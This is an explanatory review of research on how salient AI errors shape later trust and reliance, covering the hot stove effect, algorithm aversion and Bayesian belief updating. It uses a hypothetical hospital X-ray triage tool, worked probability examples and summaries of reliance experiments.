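# How visible AI failures shape later trust when people stop using the system that failed

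## Trust, reliance and learning from an AI system's errors

People who use an artificial intelligence (AI) system eventually see it make a mistake, and some of them stop using it. They then no longer see how the system performs, so they won't learn from their daily work if they have judged it too harshly or if it has since improved. Psychologists, economists and researchers in human-computer interaction have studied parts of this problem, often under different names and often in experiments without AI.

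Suppose the head of radiology at a small hospital licenses an AI tool that sorts chest X-rays. The tool clears the films it rates as normal, and the doctors read the rest. In the second week, it clears a film with a stated confidence of 99%, but the film shows a collapsed lung that any medical student would have spotted. The head of radiology switches the tool off, and the doctors go back to reading every film. Three months later, the vendor releases an update that fixes the fault.

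The head of radiology is an overseer, meaning a person or team that decides whether to use an AI system and whether to accept its output. Judging how well she has done requires separating her belief about how good the tool is, her decision whether to use it, the feedback that follows from that decision, and the tool's true performance, which can change regardless of what she does. Suppose the doctors sort 95 of every 100 films correctly, while the tool sorted 93 correctly before the update and sorts 98 correctly after it. Suppose also that she, remembering the collapsed lung, thinks the tool sorts only about 80 correctly.

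She underestimated the system from the start, but her decision was right for three months because the system's accuracy of 93 was below the doctors' 95. The decision became wrong on the day of the update, although her belief and behavior had not changed. She could not learn this from the feedback she was getting, because films read by doctors provide evidence only about the doctors' accuracy.

In *Trust in Automation*, a review of research on industrial, aviation and vehicle automation rather than AI, Lee and See (2004) distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behavior. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to engage it, or may distrust it somewhat but still rely on it because she has even less confidence in her own skills. Lee and See define trust as a feeling produced by a belief. Here, trust means the belief itself, that a system will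 perform well, because the belief is what matters for a question about learning.

### Partial and full feedback

The terms come from laboratory studies of repeated choice, which mostly involve pressing buttons for small sums of money, without AI. In the standard designs described in *Description- versus experience-based choice*, participants choose repeatedly between the same options, sometimes for 400 rounds. With partial feedback, they see only the result of the option they chose. With full feedback, they also see what the other option would have given them.

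If the head of radiology leaves the software running, so that its result appears beside each film after a doctor has read the film, she has close to full feedback because she can still check the results she no longer acts on. If the hospital has cancelled the contract, her feedback is partial because there are no results to check. Her belief and her decision may be the same in both cases, but she has a chance of noticing the update only if the software is still running.

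A tool's disagreement with a doctor is an imperfect sign that the tool is wrong, because the doctor may have misread the lung scan. If so, the disagreement will count as the tool's mistake until a later scan or a biopsy settles it.

How much someone can observe of a system after they stop using it also depends on what the system does. Lee and See contrast automation that points out possible targets, which an operator can observe without relying on it, with automation that controls a pump, which an operator can observe only while it is in control. They describe a loop in which people seldom use a system they distrust, so they learn little about it and their trust is unlikely to grow. They suggest this as one possible reason why operators' trust in an earlier experiment did not fully recover after the automation became more reliable, but the experiment was not designed to isolate this effect.

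Using a system without ever learning whether it was right is worse than getting partial feedback. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered 30 reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. Some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, and only they came to rely more on an accurate chatbot than on an inaccurate one. Missing feedback can therefore preserve too much trust as easily as too little. People who overrate a system keep using it and will discover their mistake if the correct answers ever become visible, but people who have stopped using it will not.

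### Reliance and how experiments measure it

Reliance is acting on an AI system's output. Under-reliance is not using the system, or not accepting its output, when using or accepting it would give better results. Over-reliance is accepting its output when that output is wrong or worse than the alternative. The rough equivalents in older work on automation are disuse and misuse. Both terms apply to single answers and to whole policies, and the two judgments can differ. Switching off the X-ray tool was sound policy while it got 93 films in 100 right, but there must have been some films in those months that the tool would have sorted correctly and a doctor did not.

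Most experiments measure reliance through the acceptance of advice. The participant answers a question, sees the AI's answer, and may then revise. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found this two-step design in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes the two usual scores. The switch fraction is how often people drop their first answer for the AI's. The weight of advice, for answers on a numerical scale, is how far they move toward it:

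weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (AI's answer − first answer)

Someone who first guesses 40, sees the AI's estimate of 60 and settles on 50 has a weight of advice of 0.5, because they moved halfway toward the AI's estimate. Researchers have sometimes reported this number as an objective measure of trust. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022), a paper on explainable AI, objected that the number measures reliance rather than trust, because it records what people do.

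A second method is to have people bet on either the system's forecasts or their own. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) used a plain statistical model, not AI in today's sense. In its first study, participants played a business-school admissions officer and forecast how well applicants would later do. Some first watched the model make 15 forecasts and saw the true result each time. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their pay for ten more applicants, at a dollar for each forecast within five percentile points of the true result. They made one choice for all ten and saw no results along the way, so the bet measures how far reliance drops once people have seen errors, but not how long the drop lasts.

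Willingness to pay is a finer measure of reliance. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn $0.50 for a successful diagram. The computer picked a random price, and anyone who bid at least that much paid the price (not their bid) and used the tool. Under this rule, people do best by bidding what the chance is worth to them. Average bids were $0.27 after one failure, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five.

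For a person who cares only about expected winnings, a bid of $0.27 for a $0.50 prize implies a belief that the attempt has a 54% chance of success, and a bid of $0.21 implies 42%. The success rate that participants had watched fell by 40 percentage points between those two groups, while the implied belief fell by only 12. However, bids do not measure belief directly. Part of the gap may reflect caution with money, and part may reflect doubts unrelated to the tool, since participants had to write their own instructions for it.

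In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people each chose 30 times whether to delegate to a simulated AI and accept its output or act alone. The tasks were grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. Participants received full feedback after every trial and separately reported how accurate they thought the AI was. Their belief in its accuracy was the main influence on whether they delegated. This belief also carried over between tasks. Someone whose belief was ten points higher at the end of one task began the next with a belief three to four points higher.

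The same experiment compared people's beliefs with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. If a belief of 80% has the weight of ten past cases, eight good and two bad, one more failure should lower it to 8 in 11, or about 73%. Participants revised their beliefs in the right direction, but only by about half as much as the formula prescribes. These were ordinary errors in a long run of trials, so people may not react as mildly to a missed collapsed lung.

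In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) ran a delegation experiment in which participants assigned 60 mathematics problems, one at a time, to a human or an AI. After each choice, participants learned only whether the one they had picked got it right, so they got no feedback on the AI when they chose the human. This partial feedback is much closer than full feedback to what a hospital sees after cancelling its contract for an AI system.

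To count under-reliance and over-reliance, researchers must also know who was right. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports that teams answering questions with AI help passed up correct AI advice in 3.9% of the cases where it could have helped them, and that wrong AI advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had initially been right. These percentages have different bases, so they don't show which error lost the teams more answers. Researchers also disagree about what to count. In the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, some researchers count it as over-reliance when a person keeps a wrong answer that the AI also gave. Others, following a newer approach, exclude these cases because the AI didn't change the answer.

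None of these scores would capture what happened at the hospital, because they count advice that people saw and rejected. An overseer who has switched the tool off sees no advice to reject, so the scores record no under-reliance, however much the tool has improved. Raees and Papangelis also note that most studies score each interaction separately and seldom follow reliance over time, and that 20 of the 22 studies used novices as participants. Little of the large body of research on reliance could apply to an experienced overseer three months after a failure.

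### What makes a failure salient

Not every error leads people to stop using a system. A salient failure is an error that draws attention because it is severe, public, confidently stated or made on an easy task. The collapsed lung case meets every criterion except publicity. Publicity matters because people form opinions of systems they have never used. Lee and See cite work in which gossip about a low rate of false alarms offset the slower responses that false alarms had caused. Confident errors matter because they suggest that the system's own signals will not help the overseer identify its bad answers.

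In the automation studies that Lee and See reviewed, a small fault with unpredictable effects damaged trust more than a large but constant fault, which operators can work around.

The best evidence on easy tasks comes from a separate experiment that involved AI directly. Dreyfuss and Raux told participants how ChatGPT 3.5, a long-superseded model, had done on one school mathematics problem and asked them to predict its success on another. Their estimates fell further when it had failed a problem that most people solve than when it had failed a harder one. That inference would be sensible for a human pupil, but it was a poor one here because the model's performance on these problems was unrelated to how hard people found them.

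Their field experiment used a chatbot that gives parenting advice. Parents saw failed answers that other parents had rated as equally useless, though some were rated more reasonable than others. For example, if asked which brand of car seat to buy, the chatbot might explain where in the car to install one, which is a more reasonable failure than discussing baby food. Parents' belief in the chatbot's performance fell 80% more after the less reasonable failures than after the more reasonable ones. After the less reasonable failures, 39% of parents chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% after the more reasonable ones.

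Anthis and colleagues expected the same pattern but did not find it in participants' bids, which averaged $0.23 after failures on easy diagrams and $0.25 after failures on hard ones, a difference that chance could explain. Participants' general expectations of AI performance did fall more after the easy failures. Perhaps the bids differed so little because everyone had watched ten attempts and then read a summary of the error rate, so the kind of error mattered less than it would to an overseer who remembers one terrible film and has no such summary.

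### Where the explanations part ways

Researchers hold four views of cases like the hospital's. Some think distrust lasts because people who stop using a system see no further results from it, so underestimates of the system outlast overestimates (the hot stove effect). Others think people lose confidence in a machine faster than in a human who makes the same mistake (algorithm aversion). A third group replies that stopping is often reasonable, given what the overseer knew at the time and the harm a second collapsed lung would do. A fourth group thinks the usual problem is too much trust, because most people go on accepting AI output even when it is wrong.

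More than one of these accounts can be true at once. *The Hot Stove Effect* (2023), a review chapter whose main example is restaurants rather than AI, points out that even a rational learner can end up with the sampling bias. The head of radiology could have judged the tool too harshly, stopped using it for good reasons, and then stayed away too long because no new information about it arrived. But the accounts make different predictions, and they differ on three factual questions.

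One open question is whether distrust lasts because people who stop using a tool no longer see how it performs. A study could compare two overseers who see the same failure and stop using the tool, but only one of whom continues to see its results. If the sampling account is right, that overseer's trust should recover while the other's stays the same. If distrust lasts mainly because people judge the failure harshly, seeing the results should help much less.

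Another question is whether people notice when a system they have abandoned improves. In the hospital example, all of the loss comes after the update. Overseers who occasionally retry a rejected system will discover the improvement and lose little by having left as a precaution, but those who never retry it could lose a great deal.

The last question is whether organizations behave as individuals do. A hospital might hear news about a tool that a single user would miss, through its several doctors, its purchasing office or calls from the vendor. But when the hospital cancels its contract, all of its doctors stop seeing the tool's answers on the same day.

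## The sampling account: people who leave stop learning

Mark Twain remarked that a cat that has burned itself on a hot stove will stay off cold stoves as well as hot ones. Fujikawa (2009), in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, traces the effect's name to this remark. The cat never learns that cold stoves are safe, because it would have to touch one to find out.

In 1996 James March, an organization theorist, ran simulations of learners who return less often to options that have served them badly. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this the hot stove effect. They showed that any process that repeats what has worked will favor the familiar and the safe, even if nobody dislikes risk or uncertainty, because it drops options that look worse at first than they are. They used this result to question the common explanation that people and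 organizations resist change because they dislike risk or uncertainty. The bias is strongest against risky and new options. A newly bought AI tool is often both, although their theory concerns learning and competition in general, not AI.

Jerker Denrell then applied the idea to people's opinions of each other in *Why Most People Disapprove of Me* (2005). Someone who finds a new colleague rude will avoid her and won't see her on a better day, while someone who finds her charming will have lunch with her again and soon learn whether the charm was a fluke. Bad first impressions therefore last longer than good ones, except among people who keep meeting regardless of what they think of each other, such as neighbors. Denrell uses the term "experience sampling" for learning about something from one's own encounters with it, when earlier choices determine the number and kind of encounters.

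His *Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* (2007) examines the choice between a sure payment and a gamble worth the same on average. If the gamble is as likely to pay a given amount above the average as below it, a person who cares only about average winnings may learn to prefer the sure payment, even if she follows the best possible learning policy. The preference can reverse if the gamble usually pays a little more than its average and occasionally pays much less, because most people's early experience then makes it look better than it is. Many AI tools resemble this second gamble, with long runs of good answers and a rare terrible one. If so, the theory predicts too little trust among people who met the failure early and too much among those who have not met it yet.

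### Learning which beans to eat

Fazio, Eiser and Shook (2004), in *Attitude Formation Through Exploration*, tested the idea with a computer game, again without AI. Eighty-eight students had to survive in a world that contained only beans. In each round, they saw one bean and chose whether to eat it. Eating a good bean added 10 units of energy, eating a bad one took away 10, and every round used up one unit whether or not they ate. The beans differed in shape and number of speckles, but no simple rule separated good from bad. Students learned what a bean did only if they ate it.

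After seeing 36 beans three times each, the students sorted them into good and bad. They classified 77% of the bad beans correctly but only 61% of the good ones, where guessing would have given 50%. Fazio and colleagues attribute the gap to a difference in feedback: a player who mistakes a bad bean for a good one eats it and discovers the mistake, while a player who mistakes a good bean for a bad one avoids it and never finds out. Consistent with this explanation, the gap disappeared in a second experiment among players who also saw the effects of beans they had refused.

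The gap between good and bad beans was also smaller when players had a reason to take more chances. In one version, good beans added 10 points and bad beans subtracted 2, while in another, good beans added 2 and bad beans subtracted 10. Players accepted 73% of beans in the first version and 63% in the second.

The last experiment most resembles the situation of someone who has heard bad things about an AI tool. Seventy-five students read a note, supposedly from a successful earlier player, about round beans with few speckles. Some notes praised these beans and others warned against them, and either kind could be false. Players who had read false praise ate the beans, lost energy, and by the fourth encounter were avoiding them as often as players who had read a true warning. Most players who had read a false warning never found out that the beans were good.

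Missing experience explains only part of that result. Among players for whom the beans were good, the correlation between the note they had read and their final judgment was 0.62. It fell to 0.47 when Fazio and colleagues controlled for how often each player had eaten the beans, so some players probably went on believing the note whatever they had experienced. Players also tended to call an unfamiliar bean bad if it lay midway between known good and known bad ones. They did this even when they had seen the effect of every bean in the game, so avoidance cannot explain it.

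A simulation described by Fazio and colleagues helps separate the two tendencies. A small neural network stood in for a player and learned the same game. When it received feedback only on the beans it accepted, it identified nearly all the bad beans but just 70% of the good ones. With feedback on every bean, it made no errors. Unlike the students' tendency to treat unfamiliar beans as bad, the network's was no greater than its gaps in learning could explain. The sampling effect therefore appeared without any special human sensitivity to bad news, though the students seem to have had some of that sensitivity as well.

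### Denrell's two-period model

Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, shows that the bias can arise without any error of reasoning. In his model, a learner estimates an option's average payoff. The payoffs are normally distributed with a true mean of zero. In the first period, she observes a few payoffs and averages them. In the second, she observes more, the number depending on that first average. She then averages all the payoffs she has seen.

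In Denrell's example, the learner starts with two payoffs, drawn from a distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If their average is positive, she takes ten more, and otherwise only one more. Half of learners start with an average that is too high and half with one that is too low, and the typical error is about 0.564 in either direction.

For learners who started too high, the two early payoffs are 2 of 12 in the final average. The ten new payoffs average zero, so the error shrinks to a sixth of its original size, or 0.094. For learners who started too low, the early payoffs are 2 of 3, so the error shrinks only to two-thirds, or −0.376. The mean of 0.094 and −0.376 is −0.141. Denrell reports the same mean bias and finds that 58.7% of learners finish with an average below the true value.

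His general formula is:

mean bias = − [σ√k (h − l)] / [√(2π) (k + l)(k + h)] × e^(−c²k / 2σ²)

Here k is the number of first observations, and σ is the standard deviation of the payoffs. The learner takes h further observations if her first average is above a cut-off c, and l otherwise. In the example, c is zero, so the last factor equals 1. That factor gets smaller as the cut-off moves away from the true mean, because nearly all learners' first averages then fall on the same side of the cut-off, and those learners take samples of the same size.

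If h and l are equal, there is no bias. More variable payoffs make the bias larger because first averages then tend to be further from the true mean. Raising the standard deviation from 1 to 5, for example, moves the bias from −0.141 to −0.705. People will therefore underestimate an option with erratic results more than a steady one of the same average quality.

Every learner in the model averages her own observations correctly, but learners with bad early luck go on to take smaller samples, so their early results are diluted less than those of learners with good early luck. Denrell proves that the average belief will be too low for any distribution of payoffs, as long as a better first average always leads to a larger second sample. He proves the same for learners who give recent results more weight. Even among learners who follow Bayes' rule, most end up with beliefs that are too low, although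 their average belief is not.

Earlier work on the hot stove effect assumed that people drop an option altogether. Denrell's model shows that using it less is enough to produce the effect. His example is an animal that prefers one kind of plant but comes across another while searching, so it samples the second kind less without ever avoiding it. A hospital that keeps an X-ray tool only for the night shift similarly uses the tool less without dropping it.

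The bias depends a good deal on how much people reduce their use of the option. With the other numbers in Denrell's example unchanged, the formula gives a mean bias of −0.235 if people stop sampling completely after a bad start, −0.141 if they make one more observation, and −0.034 if they make five more. People who cut their use by half therefore lose little accuracy in their beliefs compared with people who nearly stop. Those who continue at a lower rate will also approach the truth eventually, however slowly, but those who have stopped will not.

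People can also stop learning about part of a system that they still use. In *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, Rich and Gureckis found in simulations that a similar bias can arise when people categorize things by attending to only some of the things' features. By the same logic, a doctor who decides that a tool's confidence scores are worthless may keep reading its answers but never notice that the scores have become useful.

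### Five uses of an AI tool

The same reasoning applies to a tool whose answers are either right or wrong. Suppose an AI tool is right 80% of the time and the method it would replace is right 70% of the time. Many overseers try the tool separately. They know how accurate the old method is but have to learn how accurate the tool is by using it.

Each starts with what statisticians call a Beta(4,1) belief, which has the weight of five past cases, four right and one wrong. Bayes' rule then gives:

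expected accuracy = (4 + right answers) / (5 + uses)

Everyone therefore begins by expecting the tool to be right 80% of the time, which is correct. An overseer uses the tool as long as her estimate is at least 70%, and leaves for good once it falls below that. She sees the result of every use, but no results after she leaves.

If the first answer is wrong, her estimate drops to 4/6, or 66.7%, and she leaves. If it is right, her estimate rises to 5/6, and an error on the second use lowers it to 5/7, or 71.4%, so she stays. Another error on the third use lowers it to 5/8, and she leaves. An overseer who has seen one error in her first three uses leaves if the fourth answer is also wrong. Nobody leaves at the fifth use, because even if that answer is wrong, anyone still using the system has an estimate of at least 7/10, which is exactly the cut-off.

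| When overseers leave | Answers they have seen | Estimate on leaving | Share leaving if the tool is right 80% of the time | Share leaving if it is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After use 1 | Wrong | 66.7% | 20.0% | 40.0% |
| After use 3 | Right, wrong, wrong | 62.5% | 3.2% | 9.6% |
| After use 4 | Two right and two wrong, with the first right and the last wrong | 66.7% | 5.1% | 11.5% |
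| Total within five uses | | | 28.3% | 61.1% |

The shares come from multiplying the chances of each answer. For instance, the chance that the better tool gives a right answer and then two wrong ones is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 3.2%.

So 28% of overseers have left a tool that is better than what they went back to. If everyone had seen all five answers, bad luck would have left only 5.8% with an estimate below 70%. About four in five of those who left would have changed their minds by the fifth answer if they had kept watching.

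Now suppose the tool is right only 60% of the time, which makes it worse than the old method. After five uses, 39% of overseers are still using it. Because they keep learning about the tool, only 21% remain after ten uses, and all of them will leave if they continue long enough. With the better tool, the overseers who left are the ones who are mistaken, and their share cannot shrink because they have stopped learning about it. It grows from 28% after five uses to 36% after ten, as more overseers have bad luck and leave.

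More patience would help, but it would also keep more people using bad tools. Denrell and March found in their original paper that slower or less precise learning makes people more willing to try risky and new things, but also more likely to persist with bad ones. In the AI example, suppose the overseers' initial belief of 80% has the weight of ten past cases instead of five. A single early error no longer drives anyone away, and only 12% leave the better tool within five uses. But only 42% leave the worse tool, so 58% are still using it, up from 39%.

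### When the tool improves

Suppose that after the fifth use, an update makes the tool right 95% of the time. The overseers who stopped using it still expect it to be right between 62.5% and 66.7% of the time, because they see none of its new answers. By using the old method, each of them gave up 10 right answers in every 100 before the update and gives up 25 after it.

An overseer who kept using the tool will learn that it has improved. Suppose she had seen four right answers and one wrong one, and her estimate of its accuracy was 8/10. If she uses the improved tool 20 more times and gets 19 right answers, her estimate rises to 27/30, or 90%.

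Overseers who left the tool that was right 60% of the time were correct to leave, and their estimates of its accuracy, 62.5% to 66.7%, were slightly too high. But if the update also raises that tool's accuracy to 95%, they hold the same mistaken belief as everyone else who left. The head of radiology, whose decision was sound until the update, is in a similar position. This kind of distrust can start with an accurate judgment that has gone out of date, as well as with bad luck or harsh judgment.

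### How strong the effect is in practice

People do not calculate with Beta distributions, and some of their habits work against the hot stove effect. For example, they rely on small samples of past experience, which often leave out rare events. Someone who judges an option by a few remembered results may forget its occasional failures and go back to it.

Fujikawa compared the two effects in an experiment without AI, in which 42 students in Kyoto pressed buttons for small payments. The risky button paid 4 points 80% of the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of 3.2, while the other always paid 3. Students saw only the payoff from the button they pressed. A tendency to forget rare failures should have led them to choose the risky button more often, while the hot stove effect should have led them to choose it less often.

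In earlier experiments by Greg Barron and Ido Erev, participants chose the risky button in 63% of 400 rounds, which suggested that the hot stove effect was weak. Fujikawa's students chose it in only 48%. He concluded that the effect was about as important as the reliance on small samples and that the two roughly cancelled out. The difference between 63% and 48% does not by itself measure the effect, because the figures come from separate groups of students in separate laboratories. The individual results are more informative, because an average can hide students who left the better button early and almost never returned to it. Several students pressed it in fewer than 1% of the 400 rounds.

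### The two assumptions

The sampling account assumes that people learn about a system mainly by using it and that they use it more when they think better of it. If either assumption is false, a bad impression from an unlucky start is no more likely to last than a good impression from a lucky one.

An overseer can keep learning about a system without using it if they have full feedback or hear how it performs elsewhere. Second-hand reports may carry the same bias, though, and Le Mens, Kovacs and colleagues (2023) describe a "collective" hot stove effect in shared opinions. People who distrust a system also keep learning about it if their employer requires them to use it. A nurse whose ward has adopted an AI system will see it succeed and fail whatever she thinks of it, just as Denrell's neighbors keep running into each other whatever they think of each other.

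By Denrell's formula, beliefs end up too high on average, rather than too low, if people take larger samples after a bad start than after a good one. Some overseers may behave this way, because they check a tool's work only when they distrust it.

De Véricourt and Gurkan (2022), in *Is your machine better than you?*, model a person who supervises a machine through a long series of high-stakes decisions. One example in the journal version is whether to perform a biopsy. A biopsy can show whether the machine was right, but a doctor who decides against one gets no such result. The supervisor puts making the best choice for the current case ahead of learning about the machine. Under some conditions, she never settles whether it is better than she is and keeps overruling it regularly, without ever ignoring it completely. She may also become convinced that the machine is better when it is not.

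## The harsh-judgment account: machine errors count for more

In the five-use example, every overseer gave a wrong answer exactly the weight that Bayes' rule gives it, and those who left a good tool did so because of bad luck. Real overseers may give a wrong answer more weight. On the harsh-judgment account, people count a mistake more heavily against a machine than they would count the same mistake against a person, so some would abandon a good tool even if they saw all of its results. Researchers call this algorithm aversion, which means preferring a human over a better-performing algorithm, especially after seeing the algorithm err.

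### The original experiments

Dietvorst and colleagues give the example of a driver who leaves her usual route to avoid traffic and gets to work 20 minutes late. She will probably shrug off the mistake if the detour was her own idea, but if her GPS suggested it, she may be reluctant to use the GPS again.

They tested this idea in five studies with about 2,400 people, using simple statistical models. In the admissions study, one group watched the model make practice forecasts. A second group made its own forecasts and saw how far off they were, a third saw both kinds of forecast, and a fourth had no practice. Everyone then bet on either the model or themselves. In two other studies, people ranked American states by their number of airline passengers. In another, they chose between the model and a different participant.

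People's errors were consistently larger than the model's, by 15–29% when they forecast students' success and by 90–97% when they ranked states. But in all four studies that varied what people saw, those who had watched the model perform were less likely to bet on it. This was true even of people who had watched both forecasters, 83% of whom had seen the model do better. Watching the human err did not significantly reduce bets on the human.

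The effect varied in size between studies. In the first admissions study, the reported test statistics imply a correlation of about 0.38 between having watched both forecasters and betting on the human. In the two passenger studies, where the model's lead was much wider, the implied correlations were only 0.12 and 0.15. In the larger passenger study, some participants thought the model was more likely than they were to make perfect forecasts. Of these, 63% bet on the model if they had not seen it perform, compared with 55% if they had.

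Missing feedback cannot explain these results, because everyone assigned to watch the model had to watch all of its practice forecasts, however badly it began. This is the best evidence that the way people weigh errors matters even when no feedback is missing.

Participants in the first admissions study also estimated how often each forecaster came within five percentile points of the truth. The last row is calculated from the average bonus each forecaster's ten official forecasts would have earned, at a dollar for each forecast within that range.

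| What participants had seen | Estimate for the model | Estimate for themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 47% | 37% |
| Their own forecasts | 48% | 27% |
| The model's forecasts | 28% | 33% |
| Both | 37% | 32% |
| Actual success rate | 18% | 14% |

People who watched the model lowered their estimate of it by 18 points compared with people who had seen nothing, while people who watched themselves lowered their estimate of themselves by 10. Even the lowest estimate of the model was too high, so seeing its errors made people's estimates of it more accurate. Their main mistake was staying too optimistic about themselves. They relied on the model too little even though they didn't trust it too little in absolute terms.

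People's beliefs about which forecaster was better do not explain all of their bets either. People who had seen both forecasters still expected the model to do slightly better than the human, but they were less likely to bet on it than people who had never seen it forecast. Most people who were equally confident in the two bet on the human.

Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people tolerate less error from algorithms than from humans. A possible reason is that their participants thought the model was better at weighing information consistently, but that humans were better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. Someone who expects a person to correct an error and a machine to repeat it will judge the machine more harshly for the same error. That expectation was fair for a fixed formula, but is less fair for an X-ray tool whose vendor releases updates.

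Dietvorst has since studied another possible motive. In experiments described in Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, he and Soaham Bharti found that people will risk very bad forecasts for a better chance of very good ones. For example, one forecaster might always be off by 10 points, while another is exactly right half the time and off by 24 points the other half. The second has the larger average error, but someone who cares most about the first few points of error may prefer it. People with this preference could reject a consistent algorithm without judging its errors harshly. The preference is unlikely to explain the passenger studies, though, because their participants thought the model had the better chance of a perfect forecast.

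### Do people forgive humans more?

Several later experiments compare a machine's error with the same error by a person. Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova write in *To err is human, not algorithmic* that after seeing an error, people trust and use algorithms less than they do humans. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites their work for the claim that people lose trust in algorithms faster than in humans, however severe the error.

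Other results suggest that people judge whatever is new harshly. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, asked 594 people to read about a college that had tested either a human admissions officer or an algorithm. The one tested had missed 16 of 30 applicants who would fail to graduate. When the story presented human officers as the usual method, 55% of readers still recommended the human, but only 11% recommended the algorithm. When it presented algorithms as the usual method, 18% recommended the human and 19% recommended the algorithm.

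In a second story, about a loudspeaker inspector, the preference reversed. When algorithms were the usual method, 31% of readers still recommended an algorithm that had missed faulty speakers, while 7% recommended a human who had missed as many. Readers of both stories still rated the algorithm's mistakes as somewhat more serious than the human's.

The choices were hypothetical, and the usual method had other advantages. Tariq and colleagues described it as essential to the system and in use for ten years, which are reasons to keep it whether a person or a machine made the error. Still, the head of radiology had used her tool for less than two weeks when it missed the collapsed lung. She may have been reacting partly to how new it was, and she might have dismissed a newly hired doctor just as quickly.

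*People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, by Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman, defines a blatant mistake as one that even people with limited expertise can confidently recognize. In two of the paper's four experiments, one with a predictive model and one with a large language model, blatant mistakes put people off more than mistakes that were equally wrong but harder to spot. People avoided another person who had made a blatant mistake much as they avoided the algorithm. A third experiment directly replicated an influential earlier study and suggested that blatant mistakes had contributed to the aversion found in that study.

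The size of the error also matters. *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* (2022) reports two forecasting experiments in which aversion disappeared as the AI's error got smaller or the human's got larger. People turned away from an AI if its error was larger than the error they expected from a human, not merely because it did worse than they had expected. In a later version of the paper, people who learned that the AI and the human had made equal errors in the past did not abandon the AI. The paper interprets this as fairly rational updating about which forecaster is more competent.

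This differs from the 2015 result, in which many people abandoned a model they had seen do better. One possible reason is that a stated average makes the comparison easy. In the 2015 studies, people watched 10 or 15 separate forecasts, most of them visibly wrong, and had to work out whether the model had done better. An overseer who remembers individual failures is more like those people than like someone who is given two averages.

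Research on attitudes to AI in general gives little support to the idea that people are strongly and universally averse to it. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, argue that people often prefer algorithmic judgment to human judgment. This is compatible with the 2015 experiments, where people who had not seen the model perform had more confidence in it than in the human. Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, attribute the conflicting findings to differences in how capable people think AI is and how much they think a decision calls for personal treatment.

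*Not all AI is created equal* (2025) combines 440 results from 76,142 people over two decades. It finds an average aversion to AI of about a fifth of a standard deviation. If responses are normally distributed, a random response to a human would be more favorable than a random response to AI about 56% of the time. The analysis also finds that resistance depends on context, is changing quickly and often results from how researchers study it. It covers consumers' responses to all kinds of AI, so the average doesn't measure how they react to an error.

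### When a large drop in trust is reasonable

Experiments often find that trust falls more after a failure than it rises after a success. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) had 75 people pick out pictures they had seen before, with advice from an automated aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. Participants rated their trust after each of 40 trials, and failures changed their ratings more than successes did.

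If trust falls more after a failure than it rises after a success, that alone does not show harsh judgment. A failure is more surprising to someone who expects mostly successes, so under Bayes' rule it changes their estimate more. In the five-use example, a right first answer raises the estimate from 80% to 83.3%, while a wrong one lowers it to 66.7%, a drop four times as large as the rise.

Trust ratings from a study of robots fit Bayes' rule well. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), average trust on a 100-point scale rose from 65.3 to 76.5 after a robot delivered materials successfully, then fell to 57.0 after it failed. If these ratings are beliefs about the chance of success, and the first has the weight of about two past cases, Bayes' rule gives the same rise to 76.5 and then a fall to 57.8. People probably do not use a trust scale in this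 way, but a fall of that size does not prove that they overreacted.

Some reactions in the experiment by Yang and colleagues are harder to justify. When the aid was wrong, participants lost more trust in it if their own final answer was also wrong. They already knew that the aid's advice was wrong, so the bad outcome added little evidence about the aid. Similarly, a tool's failure to detect a collapsed lung is equally good evidence about its accuracy whether or not a doctor catches the problem in time, but an overseer may lose more trust if the patient comes to harm.

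People can also react too weakly. In the delegation experiment by Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, participants revised their beliefs only about half as much as Bayes' rule prescribes. This is compatible with the harsh-judgment account, because someone may learn too slowly from all results and still give failures more weight than successes. But we can't safely assume that people always overreact when a machine fails.

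### Which errors do the most damage

In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) asked 364 people to act as either military operators or social media moderators and showed them 14 images that an AI system had supposedly classified. Most groups saw one false alarm, in which the system flagged something harmless as dangerous. The alarm was either severe or mild and came first, last or at a random point.

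Average trust was lowest, at 2.72 out of 5, when the error was severe and came last. It was 3.35 when a mild error came last. One participant said the system "'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." When Freel and colleagues compared individual groups, the significant differences were all in the military setting.

The evidence that severe errors are especially damaging at the end is weaker than these averages suggest. When the researchers left out the groups that had seen no errors, severity and timing each still mattered, but their combined effect was no longer statistically significant. They also measured trust immediately after the last image, when a final error was still fresh and the system had had no chance to regain trust.

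Overseers who stop using a tool because of a failure are in a similar position. Even if the failure comes early, it is the last thing they see the tool do. Participants in the social media setting who saw an error on the first image changed their minds after watching the system get the others right, but overseers who have stopped using a tool don't see any later successes that could change theirs.

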